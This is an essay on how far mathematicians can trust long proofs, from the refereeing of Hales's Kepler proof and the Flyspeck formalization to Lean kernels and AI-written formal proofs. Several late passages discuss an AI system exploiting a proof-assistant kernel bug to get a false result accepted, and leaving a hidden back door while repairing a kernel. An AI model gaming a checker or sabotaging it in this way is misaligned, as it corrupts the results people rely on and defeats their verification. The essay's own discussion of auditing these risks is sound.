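The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, asked Hales for the paper. It had already published computer-assisted proofs, and its editors hoped to build confidence in them by checking this one completely. *Welcome to the maths lab* (Thomas, 2004) reports that Robert MacPherson, one of the editors, said "We failed" when he described the outcome to the Royal Society.

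The panel started work in 1999 under Gábor Fejes Tóth, whose father László had set out the first detailed strategy for a proof in 1953 and had suggested using computers. The referees did most of the reviewing in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest. They tested particular claims in detail and found each one essentially correct. According to *Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing* (2014), they reported in 2003 that they were "99% certain" the proof was sound but could not verify all the computer calculations. MacPherson wrote to Hales that they would not be able to certify the proof later either, because they had run out of energy. He wondered whether a clearer manuscript would have helped.

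MacPherson also repeated Ian Stewart's remark that Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem resembles *War and Peace* while Hales's resembles a telephone directory. An attentive reader of a novel will notice when a chapter contradicts an earlier one, but you have to check every entry in a telephone directory separately, because you can't judge one number from the others. In a 2006 foreword, which the 2009 revision quotes, the editors made a similar point about the proof, whose many inequalities had "little internal structure".

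In 2005 the *Annals* published a paper of about 120 pages that concentrated on the theoretical part of the proof. The full proof followed in 2006 in the more specialised *Discrete and Computational Geometry*, where the foreword said that people had not been able to check every step reliably. Accounts differ on whether the *Annals* also warned its readers. *Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing* says the editors planned a caveat and then dropped it, whereas *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* says the paper appeared with one.

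The *Annals* also adopted a policy on computer-assisted proofs, which is still on the *Editorial Board* page of the Annals of Mathematics. Referees check the human part of such a proof in the traditional way. They may not check the computer part line by line, but they examine how the authors guarded against error. Interval arithmetic can deal with rounding, for example, and repeated calculations can reveal a fault in the machine. Against programming mistakes, the editors suggest consistency checks and "surveyable" code, meaning code that an interested person can readily check is "essentially operating as claimed". This is much less than philosophers mean by the word. Even so, it is doubtful whether nearly 190,000 lines of code met it. (The journal's rule for AI assistance concerns who is responsible. Under the *Submission Guidelines* of the Annals of Mathematics, authors must declare any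 use of AI, and must themselves answer for the correctness of the paper.)

Thomas says the new policy treats computer proofs like experiments, which referees accept if they meet certain standards and which others should then try to replicate. The comparison has the same weakness as Tymoczko's, but the advice to replicate is sound, as the 1997 proof of the four-colour theorem had shown.

### What "99 per cent" could mean

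The referees can't have calculated the figure from a track record, because there were hardly any comparable proofs. It must express how confident they felt, but it isn't obvious about what. They may have meant only that the conjecture was true, but that would have added little, since most mathematicians already believed it. If they meant that every step was right as written, they were too confident, because Hales and his collaborators later found a gap. The foreword's phrase "essential correctness of the proof approach" suggests a third reading, that the approach works and its authors could repair any remaining mistakes.

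Spot checks alone could not have justified so much confidence, because one false step may invalidate a whole proof. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 inequalities and one of them is false. If you check 300 at random, you have a 70 per cent chance of missing the false one. You would have to check 990 to have a 99 per cent chance of catching it.

The panel had other grounds. Its members had studied the reasoning behind the programs, and Ferguson's and Hales's separate programs served as a check on each other. Hales also mentions an "extraordinary amount of freedom" in choosing which inequalities to use, so he and Ferguson could probably have replaced one that turned out to be false. Haken had said much the same about his configurations. On the third reading, 99 per cent seems a reasonable figure, though nobody could have distinguished it from 97.

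The panel was more certain of Hales's proof than a reader can be of most published mathematics. Bergman reported serious errors in a third of the refereed papers that Lamport later looked at. Still, the journal had good reason to ask for more certainty than usual before publication, even if that meant holding Hales to a standard that mathematicians don't apply to each other. Other mathematicians may read an ordinary proof for years to learn its methods, and some of them will notice mistakes. Hardly anyone was going to read Hales's programs for that purpose, so an error that the panel had missed was likely to go unnoticed.

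The report justified believing the conjecture and publishing the proof. It also justified building on the theorem if authors noted their reliance on it, as many did with the classification of finite simple groups. It did not justify telling readers that somebody had checked the calculations. The referees stated the limits of what they knew, which the specialists on the classification had been slow to do, so an outsider who learned of their report knew what was still in doubt.

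### Too much to check

Many who doubted the four-colour proof objected to the kind of evidence it used. Its referees nevertheless finished their work, and *Accepted proofs* (2023) suggests that a strong mathematician could be convinced within a day or two that the later, simpler version covers all the cases. The editors wanted a computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, and the referees were willing to accept one. *Proving the Kepler Conjecture* (Cambridge University Press, 2017) attributes the referees' failure to finish to a lack of time and energy.

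These two problems need different remedies. More checking won't persuade someone who thinks a computation can't be part of a proof. A reliable check will satisfy someone who accepts the computation in principle and worries only that nobody has checked it, even if the check doesn't involve a person reading. And people who are willing to judge a proof by reading it still can't do so when there is more to read than they can manage.

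The mathematician Reuben Hersh found this troubling. *Hersh on Flyspeck*, a post on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, quotes his fear that the story undermines mathematicians' long-standing faith that competent specialists can always agree, after reasonable time and effort, on whether a proof is correct. Hersh also doubted that Hales would ever finish the formal proof he had begun in response. Hales replied that the more doubters there were, "the sweeter the success, when it happens". Hales did finish the formal proof, but Hersh's concern about specialists had some basis, since no group of readers ever certified the 1998 proof.

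### Flyspeck

Hales announced the project in January 2003, frustrated with the review and wanting to bypass the referees. He called it Flyspeck, from the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". The formal proof was to cover the written argument as well as the calculations.

The first obstacle was the length of the proof, which grew to nearly 600 pages as Hales filled in the details. He feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a simpler way to divide space, and Hales rewrote the proof around it, which made the text much shorter but the calculations longer. Teams in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi shared the work. They didn't need constant supervision, because once everyone had agreed on the statement of a lemma, a formal proof of it was equally useful whoever wrote it. The Flyspeck team announced on 10 August 2014 that the formal proof was complete. It had taken about 20 person-years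 and half a million lines of proof scripts. *Forum of Mathematics, Pi* published the official account in 2017.

The team used two proof assistants, Isabelle for the list of networks and HOL Light for the written argument, the linear programs and the thousand or so inequalities. Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow proved in Isabelle that their program for generating the networks could not miss any, and Isabelle then ran the program. The revised proof needed 18,762 networks, and the search for them passed through about two billion others.

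The team could use ordinary software for the linear programs without having to trust it. Suppose, for example, that x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, that x + y ≤ 6, and that x is at least 5. Multiplying the second inequality by 1.42 and adding it to the first cancels the y terms and leaves 2.42x ≤ 11.67, so x is less than 4.83, which contradicts the third condition. Finding good multipliers can be hard, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. Outside software therefore searched for the multipliers, and HOL Light did the arithmetic. If the software had returned bad multipliers, the arithmetic would have produced no contradiction and HOL Light would have proved nothing. The revised proof had 43,078 linear programs, and checking them took about 15 hours.

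The inequalities needed far more computing. The team split them into more than 23,000 pieces and did all the arithmetic inside HOL Light, which proves the result of every addition as a theorem. This was much slower than the original programs and took about 5,000 processor-hours. A second run at Radboud University, on different machines, gave identical results.

### What was wrong with the original proof

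The worst mistake was in the text. One argument treated certain regions as simple polygons without fully justifying that this lost no generality. Hales's group noticed the gap while preparing the more detailed version for formalization, and the repair fills about a dozen pages of the 2009 revision. Thomas had reported in 2004 that the referees had checked the theoretical part successfully. Someone who trusted the part people can read and worried about the computer part would therefore have missed this error. Readers had also found mistakes in the human-readable pages of Appel and Haken's proof.

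Flyspeck also corrected hundreds of smaller errors, including a bug in the original program for generating the networks. The 1998 calculation happened not to run the faulty lines, so its output was correct, but the bug left two networks off the list in an early draft of the revised proof.

These discoveries fit the third reading of the referees' report well. The proof contained mistakes, one of them substantial, and its authors and their collaborators were able to repair every one they found. But Flyspeck checked a revised proof, which cuts up space in a new way and uses a completely different set of inequalities from the 1998 proof. Cambridge University Press wrote in 2017 that the formal proof "completely resolves the question of whether the proof is valid". Hales and colleagues more carefully say they can't assert that the original proof, or its code, is free of errors. The theorem is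 now certain, which is what most people wanted to know, and few have reason to return to the first proof.

### What people still had to trust

Anyone who relies on the formal proof has to trust HOL Light's kernel, which is only a few hundred lines long and which several people have examined closely. They also need to know that the formal statement means what Kepler meant. The team kept it short to make this easy to judge. It states that for every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a sphere of radius r contains at most

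πr³/√18 + cr²

of the balls' centres. Dividing by r³ gives π/√18 plus an error of c/r, which disappears as the sphere grows.

The biggest worry came from using two proof assistants. HOL Light can't read Isabelle's proofs, so people translated the statement about the list of networks by hand, and HOL Light took it as an assumption. Hales calls this translation "the weakest link" in the project. The two systems have very similar logics, and the translation required careful copying rather than mathematical reasoning. Still, a slip could have left HOL Light assuming something Isabelle hadn't proved. In 2018 Freek Wiedijk and John Harrison took some steps towards redoing this part in HOL Light, a task that might need about 3,000 hours of computing.

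The inequalities raised a smaller problem of the same kind, because somebody also had to check the modification to HOL Light that the team used to combine them. The team had proved the inequalities in many separate sessions, and the modified version accepted a theorem from another session only if all the definitions and axioms behind it matched exactly.

Mark Adams, who managed part of the project, replayed the main part of the proof in another system, HOL Zero. He argued that an auditor should "assume malicious intent" rather than reason that an innocent mistake is improbable. Referees have to rely on the authors' good faith for whatever they don't read. Adams meant his audit to work without that trust, even though the team had nothing to gain by cheating. Most of the audit requires no expertise in geometry. Any trained user of the two proof assistants can rerun the scripts and look for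 unapproved axioms, so a shortage of expert readers matters much less than it did in 2003.

### Hales on reliability in 2026

In October 2026, Hales returned to the subject in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, a guest post on Terence Tao's blog. He writes that what matters to him about mathematics is its consistency and "its unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". Other mathematicians would put understanding first. For Hales, a theorem that is 99 per cent certain is still unfinished, even if everyone understands the idea of the proof.

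Formal proof takes much less time than it did for Flyspeck. Hales contrasts Flyspeck, which took 20 person-years and 500,000 lines, with the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced in September 2026, for which AI produced 13 million lines in 11 days. He therefore asks whether Lean, the proof assistant that most mathematicians now use, is reliable enough to rely on for such proofs. That summer somebody had used AI to produce a formal "disproof" of a famous open conjecture, and Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. The developers released a fix within days.

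AI systems have also been searching Lean's kernel for bugs. According to Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, Hales asks how anyone could show that such a system had not left a hidden flaw, or even a back door, while scanning or repairing the code. Adams's advice no longer seems excessive in this case. An auditor who followed it would treat every change an AI system makes to the kernel as possibly hostile and have other people read it. That is practical for a kernel because it is short, but it never was for three gigabytes of code and data.

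## What a proof assistant checks and what is left to people

A proof assistant's kernel only checks whether a finished formal proof follows the rules, so an auditor can hope to read all of it. The rest of the proof assistant helps people write the proof. It can be huge and full of mistakes without causing the kernel to accept a false theorem, and a very small theorem is enough to show why.

### From a statement to an accepted theorem

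Take the statement that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. It looks too obvious to need a proof, but Lean's definition of addition consists of only two rules:

a + 0 = a

a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1

The first rule covers a 0 on the right of the plus sign, and the theorem has its 0 on the left.

A user first writes the statement in Lean's language. Lean checks that the statement is meaningful, for instance that n stands for a number, but not that it is true. The user then needs a proof, which can come from any source. A student might write an argument by induction. A more experienced user would probably type the name of a tactic, which is a small program that searches for a proof. An AI system could write the whole proof.

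Lean expands whatever the user supplied into a complete formal proof. For this theorem the proof amounts to three steps:

1. 0 + 0 = 0, by the first rule with a = 0.
2. If 0 + k = k, then 0 + (k + 1) = (0 + k) + 1 by the second rule, and this equals k + 1.
3. So the statement holds for 0, and whenever it holds for a number it holds for the next one. By induction it holds for every n.

The kernel checks that each step uses a permitted rule correctly and that the steps together prove exactly what the user stated. In type theory, the logic behind Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type, as 7 is an object of the type of natural numbers. To check a finished proof, the kernel works out its type and compares it with the statement. If step 1 had proved 0 + 1 = 1 instead, the types would not match and the kernel would reject the proof.

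Nothing in this check depends on who wrote the proof, so a mistake fails even if a famous mathematician made it. Hardwig wanted a witness to be honest, competent and careful, but a correct formal proof passes even if its author is none of these. The idea of checking proofs this way goes back to Nicolaas de Bruijn, a Dutch mathematician who began work on the proof assistant Automath in the late 1960s. Under what is now called the de Bruijn criterion, a proof assistant should produce proofs complete enough for a small, separate program to check. Sceptics who distrust the proof assistant can then use a small checker that they have read, or write their own. De Moura, Lean's creator, describes its elaborator, which expands proofs, as "untrusted by design".

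People who accept a theorem on this basis still have to trust the axioms, the kernel, the compiler and hardware that run the kernel, and the statement. The axioms are usually the least worrying of these, because most mathematicians already use them without noticing. *The Lean mathematical library* (2019) describes the three that Lean adds to its basic logic. One lets mathematicians pick an object of a type once they have shown that the type isn't empty, which implies the axiom of choice. Another makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The third lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction.

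Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who has long promoted Lean, turned the remaining worries into four questions in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He thinks people should ask them whenever someone presents a Lean proof as evidence for a theorem, especially if an AI system wrote the code.

### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

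Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean still accepts this version as a meaningful statement.

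Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover this mistake, because no proof would pass. The dangerous mistakes leave a statement true but make it weaker. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately constructed one using Goldbach's conjecture that every even number from 4 up is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 6 − 20 is 0. The misleading version requires, in effect, primes p and q such that p + q − n = 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy this for every even n from 6 up. All six kernels that checked the proof accepted it, correctly, since the statement is true even though it isn't Goldbach's conjecture.

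People have made such mistakes by accident too. DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, describe an early attempt to formalize quadratic reciprocity in Isabelle. Its definition of "prime" was so strict that no number satisfied it, which made the theorem trivially true. More often, the formal theorem is correct but people claim it proves more than it does. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that a website applied Buzzard's questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of the files, but thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. In a large release by OpenAI, Buzzard counts about 38 papers whose Lean code doesn't state the main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did.

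Someone who knows both Lean and the subject can usually judge a short statement just by reading it, but some statements depend on long definitions. People review everything that goes into Mathlib, Lean's shared library. It has over 100,000 definitions, according to Hales, but still lacks many that research mathematicians need. Just stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

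The classification of finite simple groups has the same problem. In October 2026 the company Axiom released the first complete formal proof of it. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of AI agents working under the company's engineers and mathematicians wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The theorem's statement takes only a few lines, but understanding it requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. Most of those groups are missing from Mathlib and are defined in Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems write and review while people decide what it should contain. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

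He thinks the best evidence that the formal statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The argument is good, though it sounds circular. Suppose the definition of the Monster were wrong and described some other group. The Monster would then be a finite simple group missing from the list, so the formal statement would be false and would have no proof. More generally, if each of the 26 definitions describes exactly one group and the infinite families are right, the definitions must match the 26 sporadic groups one to one, and at worst two of them have swapped names.

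The argument is weaker for the infinite families. If the groups of Lie type were defined too broadly, the list would include groups that don't belong on it, and the theorem would still be true and easier to prove. Testing the definitions helps here. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn 2026) builds eight of the families and 15 of the sporadic groups from codes, lattices and geometries, and proves their sizes and that they are simple. A proof that one of these groups is the same as Tau Ceti's group of that name would check each definition against the other. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (Van Doorn 2019), an older statement of the classification written by people without AI, defines most of the sporadic groups by presentations, which are lists of generating elements and the equations they satisfy.

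A group theorist who knows Lean would need a few weeks to read the 5,600 lines. That is a lot for one statement, but far less than the five or six years it would take to read the proof.

### Does the code compile?

Compiling a formal proof means running Lean on all of the code so that the kernel checks every theorem. This is routine for most projects, but it was not for Fermat's Last Theorem.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how the company's AI model Claude wrote the first complete formal proof of the theorem, in 11 days in August 2026. Dozens of Claude agents worked on it, with only occasional instructions from a researcher, Tianyi Peng. At first they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They did better on Prove2Me, a platform that records which statements depend on which, so that each agent could see what to prove next. The finished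 proof has 13 million lines of code, more than five times the size of Mathlib, and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. About 7 per cent of the substantive lines came from the failed early attempts. That would be alarming in an ordinary proof, but nobody needs to care how these lines were written if the kernel accepts them.

The agents followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles and Taylor's proof. It is enough to prove the theorem for exponent 4 and for odd primes. Buzzard explains in the Xena Project's *FLT* (2026) that Claude's argument covers only primes from 17 up. Other people had already formalized the theorem for a class of primes that includes all the smaller ones. A human author combining two such proofs would have to check that they used the same definitions in the same way, but Lean checks this automatically.

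When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and it gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The code compiled there, taking nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib. (He ran it in a sandbox, cut off from the rest of the machine, since code that nobody has read could in principle delete files.)

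Most people will never do this, so they depend on the word of Buzzard or somebody else. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes claims verified in Lean but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He is right that it is testimony, but it concerns something much simpler than a referee's report does. A referee reports a judgement about thousands of inferences, and a second referee may judge differently. Buzzard reports that a program ran to the end without an error, which anyone with a big enough machine can check without knowing any number theory.

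A proof that compiles today may fail under a later version of the proof assistant. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files failed under the newest release of Lean. This didn't cast doubt on the theorems, since the files still worked with the version they were written for, but people have to record the version or keep the code up to date. Size is a more serious problem. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura mentions one project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says that the current way of rechecking proofs with outside kernels won't work at that scale.

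### Does the code prove that statement?

Lean code that compiles may not prove the statement it contains, even if a reader has approved that statement. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a proof, which is useful for unfinished work. It also lets them add axioms. In 2019, van Doorn openly added an axiom called "omitted" that supplies a proof of any statement. This did no harm because the project's purpose was to state theorems without proving them, but a proof that relied on such an axiom would be worthless.

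Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, so nobody has to search the code for them, but the list takes some interpretation. Artificial Wasteland found that eight of its theorems newly depended on the axiom of choice under a new release, although nobody had changed the files. Lean had used a different proof of a minor intermediate fact.

Lean proofs sometimes use extra axioms because they take a shortcut, running compiled code and accepting the answer on trust. This is fast, but people must then also trust the compiler and all its supporting software. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, demonstrates the risk with a bogus proof that is a few lines long and gets Lean's blue check marks. It exploits a fault in the way Lean splits text, not in the kernel. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, Claude's proof of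 the theorem has no placeholders and uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it doesn't take this shortcut.

The reference manual for Lean distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are constructed to mislead the user. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is the same precaution that Adams advised for auditors of Flyspeck, not a judgement about the motives of AI systems. The blue check marks are enough for an honest proof, but for the rest the manual recommends Lean's *Comparator* tool.

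To use comparator, someone writes the theorem's statement in a short, separate file. The tool runs the proof in a sandbox so that the file can't be altered, then checks whether the proof establishes exactly that statement from the permitted axioms. A contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* recommends making such a file even for a finished proof, because it gives readers a version of the statement that is easy to inspect. Anthropic used comparator to confirm that Claude had proved Mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. A reader can therefore look at a few lines in Mathlib and see that the numbers have to be positive, without reading the other 13 million lines.

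### Does the proof exploit a fault in the kernel?

All of this depends on the kernel working as it should. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a formal "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with the help of AI. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof was wrong, but Lean's kernel had accepted it.

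According to de Moura, the kernel left out a check on one part of a complicated kind of definition. Ordinary users would never have run into the problem because Lean's front end performs that check before passing anything to the kernel. But the front end is one of the parts that nobody should have to trust, and the proof bypassed it. The developers had a fix ready an hour after they received a clear report. The Lean (2026) release notes warn that the fault could be exploited even against comparator.

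The proof had also passed nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote separately in the programming language Rust. Nanoda did not have the same fault, but Kumar's copy was a week old and had a different one that let the proof through. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen a report of nanoda's fault. An up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, was unimpressed, writing in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that had got past a proof assistant's own kernel. He compares storing complete proofs for such checkers to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find when your car breaks down that the spare doesn't work either. Two days later de Moura had a partial answer. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used a specialised security AI system to search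 Lean's kernel and had found several more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. But Selsam had gone looking for these mistakes, and nanoda had not exposed a false theorem that anyone was relying on.

Paulson's main complaint, that Lean's kernel does too much, is harder to answer. Systems such as HOL Light start from a few logical principles, and their developers build everything else from those, including the complicated definitions that caused the trouble in Lean. A mistake in that work makes a definition fail but can't lead to a contradiction. This takes a great deal of tedious construction, which Lean's designers avoided by putting the rules for such definitions directly into the kernel. Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone who cares most about soundness, and admits that his own Isabelle has had more bugs than either.

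People also began to worry that an AI system told to prove a hard theorem might find it easier to look for a bug in the proof assistant. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen this happen unless somebody asked for it. It seems sensible to check for it anyway. Developers can use the same AI systems to find bugs, and only they can fix them, so each repair leaves one fewer bug for a cheat to find.

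### Checking the checkers

The obvious response to a faulty checker is to check the checker, and then somebody has to check that check. Lean's developers have taken this further than one might expect.

They began by encouraging people to write more kernels. Breitner counts 36 in the Kernel Arena, a public site that tests them on the same examples. Its Lean page has 140 proofs that a kernel should accept and 97 that it should reject. These tests catch known mistakes, including the one behind the Collatz proof, but a kernel can pass every test and still have a fault nobody has thought of.

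A proof can rule out faults that nobody has thought of. Claude wrote a new kernel, con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision, along with a proof that it is consistent. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a body of Lean code, everything in that code can be interpreted as sets so that all its theorems are true. A contradiction is never true, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one. It is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, people used con-leche, among other tools, to check it.

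Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent, but you still gain a good deal from that proof if you distrust the official kernel. You no longer have to trust the kernel with every proof anybody might submit, including those designed to fool it. You only have to trust that it checked this one proof correctly. The proof is public and doesn't change, so people can check it with as many other kernels as they like.

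You also have to trust the software that turns con-leche into a running program. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a memory error in Lean's runtime, the code every Lean program needs while running. The program that triggered the error had a correctness proof, but the proof did not cover the runtime. To guard against such errors, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A fault in Lean's compiler or runtime is very unlikely to appear in Rust's as well. Lean now comes with con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean, and a user can run all four kernels on a proof with a single command.

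Some possible sources of error remain. The processor might make an error, though people can rerun the check on another. Someone has to read the statement that con-leche is consistent and make sure it means what it should, which is Buzzard's first question again. The consistency proof also assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent, and no amount of work can remove that assumption. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system able to express ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so a proof in Lean that Lean's rules are consistent has to assume something those rules don't provide.

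So a proof assistant makes the regress much smaller but doesn't end it. A mathematician who once had to trust hundreds of authors and referees can now trust a few short programs, a few definitions and some set theory. I think most of the remaining doubt should be about the definitions, since they differ from theorem to theorem, whereas thousands of people use the same kernels.

### What Lean's logic assumes

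Even a perfect kernel would only enforce Lean's rules, and the rules themselves might lead to a contradiction. In 1901 Bertrand Russell found such a contradiction in the set theory of his time, where the set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself exactly when it isn't. Type theory makes it impossible to write down such a set. Most mathematicians instead avoid the contradiction by working with the ZFC axioms of set theory, and they would like to know whether Lean is any riskier than ZFC.

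Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if ZFC together with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is consistent. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations on sets. ZFC doesn't prove that any exist, but set theorists have worked with them for about a century without finding a contradiction. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) add in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that Lean's logic and this extension of ZFC prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

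Lean therefore assumes more than ZFC. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (2026) confirms that this strength does not come from the axiom of choice. It proves that a type theory like Lean's, with ordinary logic but without choice, is enough to show that ZF (ZFC without choice) is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, ZF can't prove that type theory consistent unless ZF is itself inconsistent.

This makes little difference to someone who wants to know whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true. If the theorem were false, there would be four numbers that violated it, and Lean could check them by plain arithmetic. Lean would then have proofs of both the theorem and its negation. So the theorem is true unless Lean's logic is inconsistent, whatever you think of inaccessible cardinals. An inconsistency there would be a major discovery in set theory, with consequences well beyond Fermat's Last Theorem.

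### Whether a formal proof confirms the written one

Mathematicians often say that a written proof is correct if someone could, with enough patience, turn it into a formal one. DeDeo and Duede point out that this can mean either that some formal proof of the theorem exists, which is all the weaker reading requires, or that there is a formal proof that follows the written proof's reasoning.

They illustrate the difference with a faulty version of Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime. Suppose N is the largest prime, and let M be the product of all the numbers from 1 to N, plus 1. No number from 2 to N divides M, so M is prime, and it is larger than N, which is a contradiction. The mistake is to conclude that M is prime. If N is 5, M is 121, which is 11 × 11. (Euclid's argument needs only that M has some prime factor, which must be larger than N.) Lean has correct proofs that there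 is no largest prime, but they do not make this argument valid.

DeDeo and Duede say that a formal proof corresponds to a written one if it represents the theorem adequately and tracks the steps of the argument. To check this, people can look for similar structure in the two proofs, find out whether someone wrote the formal proof by following the written one, or see whether either proof helps to explain the other. None of these checks is conclusive, so DeDeo and Duede hold that formalization can give a written proof only inductive support, not the deductive certainty people hope for.

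Tracking is the harder condition to judge, since the output of a tactic can be unreadable. Formal proofs help by breaking an argument into many small results with readable statements. DeDeo and Duede mention a paper with 17 numbered or named results whose formal version has at least 910 declarations. A reader can compare the statements of these declarations with the paper without studying their proofs.

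Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, which a faithful translation requires, is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve. They also argue that the Lean proof OpenAI published with its Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written proof. Their theorem is about all possible texts, so it doesn't imply that people can't settle what a particular page means, as mathematicians do every day. Such a mismatch matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse its lemmas. But it doesn't cast doubt on the result if the formal statement correctly expresses it, because Lean has checked a proof of that statement, even if it isn't the proof in the paper.

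Representation is therefore enough for a community that only wants to know whether it may build on a theorem. Tracking matters for other purposes, which are often the ones mathematicians care about. Buzzard was already 99.9 per cent sure of Fermat's Last Theorem, and says mathematicians learned "essentially nothing" new about it from Claude's formal proof. He is more interested in what formalization will reveal in papers that rely on results "known to the experts".

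The classification has already provided an example. Axiom's agents worked from the original articles, and in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report an error in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. According to Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. The agents proved the theorem another way. If Axiom had published only the code, everyone would have known that the classification was correct, but group theorists could have gone on teaching the faulty argument.

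## How much confidence several imperfect checks give

A formal proof could expose a mistake like the one in the argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, but most theorems still have no formal proof, so people have to judge them by checks that sometimes fail. A simple calculation suggests that people should put very little trust in long proofs.

Suppose a proof has 10,000 steps and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that every step is right is 0.99999 to the power of 10,000, or about 90.5 per cent, so even a very careful author has about a 9.5 per cent chance of making at least one error. *Reliability of mathematical inference* (Avigad 2020) gives the example of someone who misjudges one step in a hundred. This person has only a 37 per cent chance of judging 100 steps all correctly, and less than a 2 per cent chance with 400. Even a straightforward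 result about whole numbers can take thousands of steps when written out in full from the axioms. Yet people plainly can do mathematics reliably, so the calculation must leave something out.

### Why a proof is sturdier than a chain

Most errors are not fatal, though the calculation treats them all as if they were. When Bergman found a serious error in a paper, the stated result was false less than half the time. If authors could repair nine errors out of ten, the chance of a fatal one in the 10,000-step proof would fall from 9.5 per cent to about 1 per cent.

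Avigad describes habits that make errors easier to repair and to notice. Mathematicians divide a proof into lemmas, so an author can often fix one lemma without changing the rest of the proof. They also state lemmas as generally as they can. A more general statement is more likely to be false, but it is also easier to test. Suppose an author claims that (ab)² = a²b² in every group. A reader can try this on the symmetries of an equilateral triangle, taking a and b to be flips about two different axes. Repeating either flip undoes it, so a²b² changes nothing. But ab rotates the triangle by a third of a full turn, so (ab)² does change it, and the claim is false. The same mistake would be harder to spot in the middle of a long argument about one particular group.

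Results also tend to be supported in more than one way. If three independent ways to reach a conclusion each have a 25 per cent chance of failing, all three fail only one time in 64. Two independent proofs of 10,000 steps, each with a 9.5 per cent chance of containing an error, both contain one less than 1 per cent of the time, whereas a single chain of 20,000 steps with the same error rate per step would contain one 18 per cent of the time.

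Avigad uses these points to defend the view that an informal proof is correct if it shows that a formal one exists, but the habits reduce error whether or not that view is right. Larvor (2022) replies in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference* that critics of the view can welcome the same observations. Two of those critics, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that some incorrect proofs have been exceptionally valuable.

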